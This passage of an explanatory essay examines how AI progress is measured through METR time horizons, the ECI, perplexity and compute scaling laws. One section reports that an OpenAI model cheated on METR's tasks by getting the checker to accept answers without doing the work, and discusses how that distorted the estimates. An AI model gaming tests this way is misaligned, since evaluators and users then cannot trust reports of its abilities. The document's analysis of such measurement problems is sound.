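By then the bigger problem was that there were too few tasks the best models couldn't do. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than 8 hours in METR's data and found that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, including four it solved reliably. In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

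A month later METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR's tasks could not distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different difficulty in June, because it cheated. A model cheats on a test of this kind when it gets the checking program to accept an answer without doing the job that the task describes. Metavert gives the three results that METR obtained:

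- about 11 hours if a run with cheating counts as a failure
- about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs where it cheated overstates its ability if it cheated mainly on tasks it could not otherwise do. The problem is worst near the top of the range of task lengths, where the estimate depends on a handful of tasks.

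METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

These figures allow a rough test of whether progress sped up again in late 2025. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, and Astra followed seven months later. If the horizon had kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 46 hours by then. If progress had become twice as fast, it would have reached nearly 180. Astra's horizon of a working week is around 40 hours, so the steady trend fits much better.

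However, this test is weak. The starting figure of 12 hours could be anything from 5 to 66, and the new estimate comes from different tasks. In addition, Astra is an OpenAI model, while the evidence for the later speed-up comes mainly from Anthropic.

### Errors in the human times

METR's estimates can be no better than its human timings, which are weakest for the longest tasks, the ones that matter most today. In the January version, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Fithian found that, across the whole collection, METR used a time supplied by an expert for 29% of tasks because it had no measurements or judged them invalid.

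Measured times are noisy as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task that truly takes four hours could easily be recorded as taking one hour or twelve.

Noise of this kind raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The tasks with the highest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to have been a little lucky. A model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it really did.

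METR tried several reasonable changes to its analysis, and the table shows roughly how each affects the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The figures for noise and for capped lengths apply METR's general result for recent models to Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat every task as at most 8 hours long | 10 to 11 hours |
| Treat all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
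| Correct for noise in task lengths | about 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The last result comes from Opus 4.6's improvement on a few machine-learning tasks. The small part of its collection that METR has published includes five demanding tasks from a set called RE-Bench. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between 0% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR thinks the improvement is genuine, since Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Even so, a few tasks, all of one kind, added almost five hours to the model's horizon.

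These changes all lower the estimate, but another correction raises it. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out many slow workers because they are more likely to give up or run out of time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Such errors affect the estimated level of AI capability more than the estimated pace of progress. If every human time were 50% too long, every model's horizon would also be 50% too long, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

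An error that grows with the length of the task does affect the measured pace. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 1 hour one year and 4 hours the next, which implies a doubling time of six months. If METR has overestimated only the longer tasks, and the second horizon is really 2.8 hours, the doubling time is about eight months. The chart could also understate recent growth. If METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers, those tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy ones had done them too. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

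The assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time causes problems in a different part of the chart. Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. With this curve, the horizons of several models in the 2-to-15-minute range fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are in that range, so the part of the chart just before the 2024 speed-up is less certain than its smooth trend suggests. It is also unclear whether multiplying the horizon by a given factor in that range represents as much progress as it does elsewhere on the scale.

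### Benchmark tasks and real work

Critics of the chart most commonly object to the conclusions people draw from it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share it often imply or say that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But most jobs do not consist of self-contained, automatically marked programming tasks.

METR agrees with much of this. It says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. It also compares its human workers to new hires or freelance contractors, who start a project knowing nothing about it. An experienced employee who already knows the code may do the same task much faster, so a model with a two-hour horizon may save that employee far less than two hours.

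METR also accepts that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. The original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that they did substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, because code can pass every test and still have problems that would make a colleague refuse to merge it.

The November update includes some tasks that call for judgement. Besides asking models to design evaluations, METR had them score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. It also quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones.

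If messy work only lowered every model's horizon by a fixed factor, the chart would still show the right pace, and real work would follow the benchmark with a delay. But Naam argues that the gap between them is widening. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with the 80% horizons expected from the same models' ECI scores. The expected horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than such extrapolations predicted.

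Naam's largest figures depend heavily on extrapolation, though. He puts the expected 80% horizon at the start of September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate must have been about 12 minutes. METR had not measured an 80% horizon of that length. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February, it would reach about 4.4 hours by September, or about 22 times OpenAI's estimate. That gap is still very large, but much of the 133-fold figure comes from the method of converting ECI scores into hours.

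An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. One objection Naam answers is that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of even the shortest requests were impossible, or too vague for anyone to carry out, no model could reach 80% at any length. A company's internal horizon may therefore partly measure how well its staff write requests, which affects how useful AI is to them but not what the model can do.

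### Other fields

In July 2025 METR also looked beyond software, comparing time horizons on nine benchmarks from several fields. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects that horizons for all economically valuable work would differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might manage a day's work in one field and only a few seconds' work in another.

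If horizons in two fields grow at the same rate, even a large difference between them represents a fairly short delay. If horizons double every four months, a field where they are 100 times shorter is about 27 months behind. This calculation doesn't apply if progress in the lagging field depends on something software doesn't need, such as robots or feedback that takes months to arrive.

The measure works poorly in some fields, because the time a task takes a person does not reliably predict whether a model will fail it. Fithian cites METR's own attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where the correlation was low. A person needs two hours to watch a two-hour film, for instance, but a question about its opening scene may be easy for a model. Fithian also cites 2026 work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically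 relevant tasks. On METR's software tasks the relationship is strong overall, so the doubling times are better evidence about programming than about office work in general.

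## Whether any scale can show acceleration

The ECI has risen in a roughly straight line since 2024, while METR's time horizons, plotted in hours, curve upwards ever more steeply. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, then a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argued that the two charts show nearly the same picture on different axes, and that neither axis measures how much better AI has become. Lewis accepts that newer models are generally better than older ones, but objects to words such as "accelerating" and "levelling off". These words compare the sizes of improvements, and nobody has a scale for AI capability on which those sizes have a fixed meaning.

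### What a claim about pace requires

Scales differ in how much their numbers mean:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race show who beat whom, but the winner may have been a tenth of a second ahead of the runner-up and the runner-up a minute ahead of the next person.
- On an interval scale, equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as one from 100°C to 120°C, and it is still half as large in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36). But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary.
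- A ratio scale also has a true zero. Ten kilometres is twice as far as five, and the same is true in miles.

An ordinal scale is enough to show that AI is getting better. Showing that it improved more this year than last requires an interval scale, and calling a model "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale. Anyone can stretch or squeeze parts of an ordinal scale without changing the order, which is how the eight invented scores in the first section could speed up on one axis and stall on another.

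Benchmark scores form a ratio scale as counts of correct answers, since 20 is twice as many as 10, but not necessarily as measures of ability. Inferring ability from a score takes two steps. Suppose that one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4. The first step is from their marks to their ability to answer questions of that kind. The two extra marks could reflect a small difference in that ability or a large one, depending on how hard those two questions were. The second step is from that ability to being good at mathematics. The marks will probably put the students in the right order even if both relationships are loose, but they will show the size of the gap accurately only if both are nearly exact.

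In sport, sometimes only the second step fails. A stopwatch measures sprinting speed on a ratio scale, and speed helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

How much an extra point matters also depends on the task. An autopilot that chooses the right control input 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. But a system that made a scientific breakthrough in 5% of its attempts would be extraordinary.

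### Where the ECI's units come from

Like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, changing the units of an index does not affect comparisons between gaps. Epoch AI made such a change to the ECI, which it originally reported in units in which the frontier rose by about 0.6 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the current scale, that gap is about 13 points.

The spacing of the units is a bigger problem, because it depends on Epoch AI's assumption that a logistic curve relates capability to scores. Suppose three models released a year apart score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1. On the logistic curve, the gains are 1 unit and 2 units, so progress was twice as fast in the second year. Statisticians also use S-shaped curves that approach one end more gradually than the other. On one of these, the log-log curve, the second gain is 2.7 times the first. On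 its mirror image, the complementary log-log curve, it is 1.4 times. The models rank in the same order on all three curves, but how much progress sped up depends on which curve is used.

Lewis says that other curves can fit the benchmark data as well as the logistic curve, but concedes that the choice makes little difference to the overall shape of the ECI chart. Replacing every score with the model's rank gives a similar chart, and the correlation between score and rank is about 0.97.

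A more important assumption of the ECI is that the curve relating capability to score has the same basic shape on every benchmark, although benchmarks can differ in difficulty and discrimination. On any one benchmark, this makes a rise from 27% to 50% count as about the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. There is no particular reason for this to be true of a mathematics exam, a board game and a set of programming jobs alike. If we assume only that better models tend to score higher, the data can rank the models but not measure the gaps between them.

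Under the stricter assumption that every benchmark has the same discrimination, the ECI would become a Rasch model, in which one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. That would be a real interval scale, closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. But it would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. A model can beat another on a coding test 999 times out of 1,000 without being 999 times as good a programmer, so the second step would be as uncertain as before.

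The index also uses little data for a method of this kind. Epoch AI fits it to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, most of which have results on only a minority of the benchmarks. By comparison, designers of human ability tests may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

### Whether the 2024 break is an artefact

These doubts matter most for 2024, when several measures bend upwards at about the time that reasoning models arrived. Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could have produced some or all of the bend while AI itself improved at a steady rate. The mechanism would work like this:

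1. From 2024 onwards, researchers published many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning.
2. The new benchmarks discriminate more sharply, so the same improvement in a model raises its score by more.
3. As models saturate the older tests, the new ones have more influence on the index, which comes to measure mainly the skills that reasoning models are best at.
4. Models that improve at a constant rate then climb the index faster than before, and the trend line bends.

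To illustrate the third step, suppose models gain 1 unit a year in general knowledge and 3 units a year in reasoning, and neither rate changes. An index that weights knowledge at 80% and reasoning at 20% rises by 1.4 units a year. If new tests shift those weights to 30% and 70%, the index rises by 2.4 units a year. Its growth rate has increased by about 70%, although models are improving at the same rate as before in both skills.

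Epoch AI's equation divides by each test's discrimination, so sharper tests would not by themselves make progress appear to accelerate if Epoch AI estimated that number correctly. But the method it used at the time also shrank the differences between these estimates, a common precaution with sparse data. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones with this shrinkage and about twice without it. If the true figure is 2 and the index corrects for only 1.5, it overstates progress on the newer tests by a third. That is less than half of the roughly 90% speed-up Epoch AI reports, so the change in the mix of skills would have to explain the rest.

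The other measures in Epoch AI's study fit this account loosely. WeirdML, which showed no break, is a single test with fairly low discrimination. The mathematics index did show a break, and it includes one test from before 2024, MATH Level 5, whose discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than that of the later, harder tests. The index's break also looks smaller than the ECI's, although Lewis admits that this may be a wishful reading of the chart.

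METR's tasks have a similar join. About a quarter are short actions that take a person seconds or minutes, and most of the rest come from a separate collection of longer jobs. Progress on the suite speeds up at about the point where models have solved these short tasks. Longer jobs should separate models more sharply, because they require many correct steps in a row. An agent that improves from 90% to 95% on a single step also improves from 12% to 36% on a job with 20 such steps, and in log-odds the second gain is nearly twice the first. The join would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted its failures on short tasks as successes. A single curve fitted to two sets of tasks with different slopes has a slope somewhere between them, and without those failures it can fit the steeper set more closely.

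None of this is conclusive, since the new tests and the reasoning models arrived together and for related reasons. Benchmark writers aim for tasks that separate the best current models, so a real speed-up in reasoning would also have led them to write more reasoning tests. A real speed-up and an artefact of the new tests would therefore look much the same in the data.

Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, which points to another distortion in METR's chart. Frontier horizons were in that range shortly before the 2024 speed-up, so a small gain in ability could have lengthened them a great deal. But this would cause only a one-off burst, and growth stayed fast afterwards. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 six months later, the horizon went from about three and a half hours to 12, doubling every three and a half months. The average doubling time since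 2019 had been seven months.

The best evidence that the 2024 speed-up is not purely an artefact of the tests comes from comparing companies. If sharper tests alone had caused the break in the trend, it should appear for every developer at once, but nostalgebraist finds it in OpenAI's models and not in Anthropic's. A shift in the tests towards reasoning could explain this difference, because OpenAI had reasoning models first. Even then, the models would really have changed, and the tests would only have exaggerated the change. The new benchmarks probably make the speed-up look larger than it was, but they are unlikely to have created it.

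### Hours and the logarithm of hours

Time horizons may not avoid the problem of units, even though an hour has a true zero and a fixed length. Lewis found that the logarithm of a model's horizon closely follows the percentage of METR's tasks that it solves, with every 6 percentage points worth about one doubling. A model family that improves from 50% to 68% has therefore multiplied its horizon by about eight. The same results form a nearly straight line when plotted as percentages and curve sharply upward when plotted as hours.

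This pattern is a real finding, because METR timed people separately and might have found no such relationship. Lewis thinks it may reveal more about people than about AI. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. Someone who can recall 7 × 8 in a second might need weeks with the textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. Differences between people also multiply the time. METR's engineers did some tasks from its own code about ten times faster than the outside workers it hired, though few would call them ten times as able. If difficulty and time are related in this way, steady gains in ability will produce exponential growth when measured in hours.

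Treating hours as units of ability leads to an absurd result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes, which is more than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. On this scale, one version change was a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to late 2025. Adding a constant or changing the unit makes no difference, because neither changes the relative sizes of the gaps.

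The example is somewhat unfair, as Lewis partly admits. Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its estimate is very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the same step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any quantity that keeps doubling will produce comparisons like this, since each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

METR plots its main chart on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of the time horizon covers the same distance. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, so there were about 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 and 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The version change is therefore about a tenth as large as the progress before it, which is much easier to believe than the linear axis's result, where the version change is larger than all the earlier progress. On the logarithmic axis, a constant doubling time is steady progress, and only a shorter doubling time counts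 as a speed-up. People who call AI progress explosive because horizons grow exponentially are relying on the linear axis.

### Replies to the argument

Epoch AI's main reply would be that several measures agree. It describes the ECI's 2024 speed-up as consistent with a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons that October. Agreement is good evidence when the measures could have gone wrong independently, but these measures share the logistic equation, a focus on mathematics or programming, and a shift towards harder reasoning tasks in the same period, so a single distortion could affect all of them. Checks within one measure don't help either. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times hardly change when the human timings do, but this concerns errors in the hours and leaves open whether a doubling always represents the same gain.

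Many decisions don't need an interval scale. A bank that wants to know whether AI can find flaws in its software more cheaply than a security firm needs only to compare the two and note the date. Someone could list a hundred such thresholds in advance and record when AI crosses each one. This works well for individual questions, but the rate of crossings can't establish whether progress is accelerating. If AI crosses five thresholds one year and ten the next, progress may have sped up, or the list may include a group of jobs so similar in difficulty that AI crossed their thresholds at about the same time.

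People can also compare some gaps without any numbers. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, although democracy has no unit. Similarly, almost anyone who used the models would say that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger than the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Rough judgements like these would probably be enough to detect a tenfold change in the pace of progress. But the speed-ups in dispute are closer to twofold, and whether a change of that size shows up can depend on the choice of scale.

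Lewis suggests that money may be the least bad measure. A dollar is a real unit, and what customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, but not how much more the model can do. Spending also depends on prices, competition, subsidies and how quickly firms reorganise their work, so revenue can surge after a small improvement that makes a product usable, or lag behind a large one.

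Scientists once had similar trouble with temperature. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so thermometers made with them gave degrees of different sizes. Scientists settled what a degree should be only after a long period of improving their instruments and theory in turn. AI has no such theory yet. One of the few hopeful signs Lewis mentions is that a model's prediction error falls in a regular pattern as developers train it with more computing power.

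### Perplexity as a rival scale

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using that error to track AI progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data, so the best way to track its progress is to measure how well it predicts that data.

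The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. OpenAI measures the loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the reported losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability given to the correct piece rose from 37% to 47%.

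This scale avoids several problems with benchmarks. It needs no assumed curve, nobody has to keep writing harder questions, and models are still well short of perfect prediction. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Lewis's first step is nearly exact on this scale, because the loss directly measures how well a model predicts a given text. The second step, from prediction to useful ability, is still open. Lewis compares the loss to reaction time in people, which has proper units and some connection with intelligence, although halving a person's reaction time does not double their intelligence.

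Pachocki also wanted AI companies to use the measure to control their pace. They would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, followed with an essay on 30 November. The Rupture Brief points out that neither essay provides for outside checks.

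Such a limit could work with an ordinal scale, since it requires only that a lower loss reliably means a more capable model. Anthropic's reply shows that this does not always hold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set out three drawbacks. The table shows each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's capability index, using some of Kaplan's figures as collected by a Japanese site in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

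| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. It was a very large model without the reasoning training that o3 received, and loss measures only pre-training. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than 1 point, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Nearly all of its lead must therefore come from what OpenAI did after pre-training, mostly reinforcement learning.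 These scores have the same problem with units as any other index, but the argument depends only on their order.

Kaplan has two other objections to a limit. Companies could change the figure by adjusting the training recipe or the test format. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover and which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures that includes general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

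There is also a mathematical reason why better prediction need not mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate, because perplexity also rewards confidence. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 55% to the right answer on every yes-or-no question. It is always right, and its perplexity is 1.8. Another assigns 95% to the right answer on nine questions out of ten and 5% on the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time but has a lower perplexity, 1.4.

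Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each measures its loss on its own code. Kaplan suggests comparing only the slopes of their curves. Even a slope can mislead if the training data change, since a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they trained small models on data collections from different years, so they gave up on comparing losses and used ten benchmarks instead.

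### What perplexity shows about pace

OpenAI's curve has the sharpest bend of any measure so far, in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to the losses of the company's models and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The lack of a comparable bend in 2024 doesn't count against the speed-up attributed to reasoning models, because a measure of pre-training could not have detected it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable.

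The sevenfold figure may partly result from how it was measured. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that it may not have corrected for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that the test uses only a small amount of text.

Even if the bend is real, it may be a recovery from a slow period. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The decline before February would then be unusually slow for the field, and the faster decline would last only until OpenAI caught up. Anthropic's curve also ends with a steep drop. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes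 an unreleased Anthropic model from November with a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. This suggests that better pre-training is still producing more capable models, though a single model is weak evidence about the rate.

The broader indexes have not bent nearly as sharply as OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR offered on 5 December to explain the difference. Models differ in how much they benefit from writing a longer answer, and this affects scores on the ECI and on METR's own index, the MCI, but not perplexity. A model could therefore become much better at predicting the next piece of text without an equally large gain on tasks where it has time to think. If the hypothesis is right, the bend in the loss and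 the straighter line on the indexes could both be accurate, because they measure different abilities.

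## Computing power, scaling laws and the case for a slowdown

The loss that OpenAI proposed as a yardstick falls in a regular way when developers train models with more computing power, or compute. Companies rely on that regularity when they spend billions on data centres. But steady gains need inputs that keep multiplying, and chips, electricity and money can't multiply at today's rate for long. The case for a slowdown is that these inputs will grow more slowly at some point in the next few years and that progress will slow with them, though not necessarily stop.

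### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to its training compute. In its simplest form:

loss = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*a*)

- *C* is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations.
- *E* is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because some text is unpredictable. Nobody can foresee the next number in a list of lottery results.
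- *k* × *C*^(−*a*) is the reducible error, where *k* is a constant and *a* sets how fast this error falls.

If *a* is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Cutting the remaining reducible error by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

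In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. With this exponent, each step would have cut the reducible error by only a fifth, yet GPT-4 could do a great deal that GPT-3 could not. A small fall in loss can therefore bring a large gain in usefulness, though the formula doesn't predict which abilities will improve.

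Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. If compute grows fourfold a year, the reducible error in the example falls by 6.7% a year and halves in ten years. If compute only doubled each year, it would still grow exponentially, but the error would fall by 3.4% a year and take twenty years to halve.

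### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assume that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute too, and that good ideas may get harder to find. Once growth has settled down, these assumptions give:

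growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

- *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
- *λ* is how strongly algorithmic progress responds to more compute for experiments.
- *β* is how quickly progress gets harder as algorithms improve.

All three are constants, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

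The researchers tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with some levelling off at the highest levels of compute.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown starts.

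However, the formula fits recent history badly. Horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that. For the formula to explain this, compute would have had to start growing much faster. But OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Whitfill and colleagues themselves found a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. Those who expect a slowdown suggest that reinforcement learning raised the pace instead, and think most of its boost can happen only once.

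### Earlier claims of a wall

In late 2024 many people began saying that pre-training had hit a wall, meaning that training larger models on more text no longer improved them enough to justify the cost. Todd finds this ironic because the ECI had already moved onto its faster trend by then.

The claim was partly right about pre-training, at least at OpenAI, whose models' loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It was wrong about AI progress, because reasoning models kept improving with much the same pre-training. The stall in pre-training also turned out to be temporary. Anthropic apparently trained a new model from scratch for Mythos, and Wiblin reports a rumour that it has about five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the earlier Opus models. The loss of OpenAI's models also began to fall quickly in February 2026.

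The next disappointment was GPT-5 in August 2025, which the public saw as a flop even though it was on the existing trend. That autumn, many people in the industry thought AI could not do significant jobs until it became 100 times more reliable, learned continually from experience or gained some other major improvement in design. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, and over the next month tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave it to do sizeable projects alone, although Wiblin saw no progress on any of the supposed obstacles.

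### Why reinforcement learning could grow so fast

Developers used very little compute for reinforcement learning in the first reasoning models. Ord puts the total training compute at about 1.01 times that of the underlying model, so multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten added little to the total. The same increase adds much more once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the total.

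In the table, pre-training stays fixed at 1 unit while reinforcement learning grows tenfold at each step. The last column shows how long a company's training budget would take to grow enough to cover each step if it grew fourfold a year.

| Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Share of total | Rise in total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% | 1.09-fold | 3 weeks |
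| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.8-fold | 5 months |
| 10 | 11 | 91% | 5.5-fold | 15 months |
| 100 | 101 | 99% | 9.2-fold | 19 months |

Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of the total budget provides 100 times as much of it for twice the money. The next hundredfold increase requires 50 times the budget and takes almost three years. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the whole budget. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain in ability, progress from reinforcement learning has to slow sharply once it reaches around 50% of the total.

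Companies may have reached that mark some time ago. A chart at the July 2025 launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, suggested that xAI had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up their rate of growth in reinforcement learning for only one or two years.

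Ord also argues that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as letting the model think for three times as long.

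Ord extends the comparison to pre-training. Other researchers estimate that 100 times the pre-training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times the thinking, so matching the gain from one GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing each chip with five data centres as large as the original and using five years of the world's electricity.

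The millionfold figure is much less reliable than the argument about shares. It is the product of two rough conversions, one of them based mainly on OpenAI's mathematics results, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. It also depends on developers continuing to use the same training methods at the same efficiency. The argument about shares doesn't depend on the conversions or on training methods staying the same, because no share can exceed 100%.

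### Whether the predicted slowdown has arrived

The early 2026 prediction that growth in time horizons would slow again is based on this argument. Its author's best guess was that the slowdown would begin in 2026 and that the doubling time would be back at seven months in 2027.

The slowdown had not appeared by December 2026. Wiblin still found a doubling time of four months in July, and the latest reported figure is 3.6 months. If the doubling time had returned to seven months in February, the frontier horizon would have been about 24 hours in September, when GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, but the ECI shows no slowdown either.

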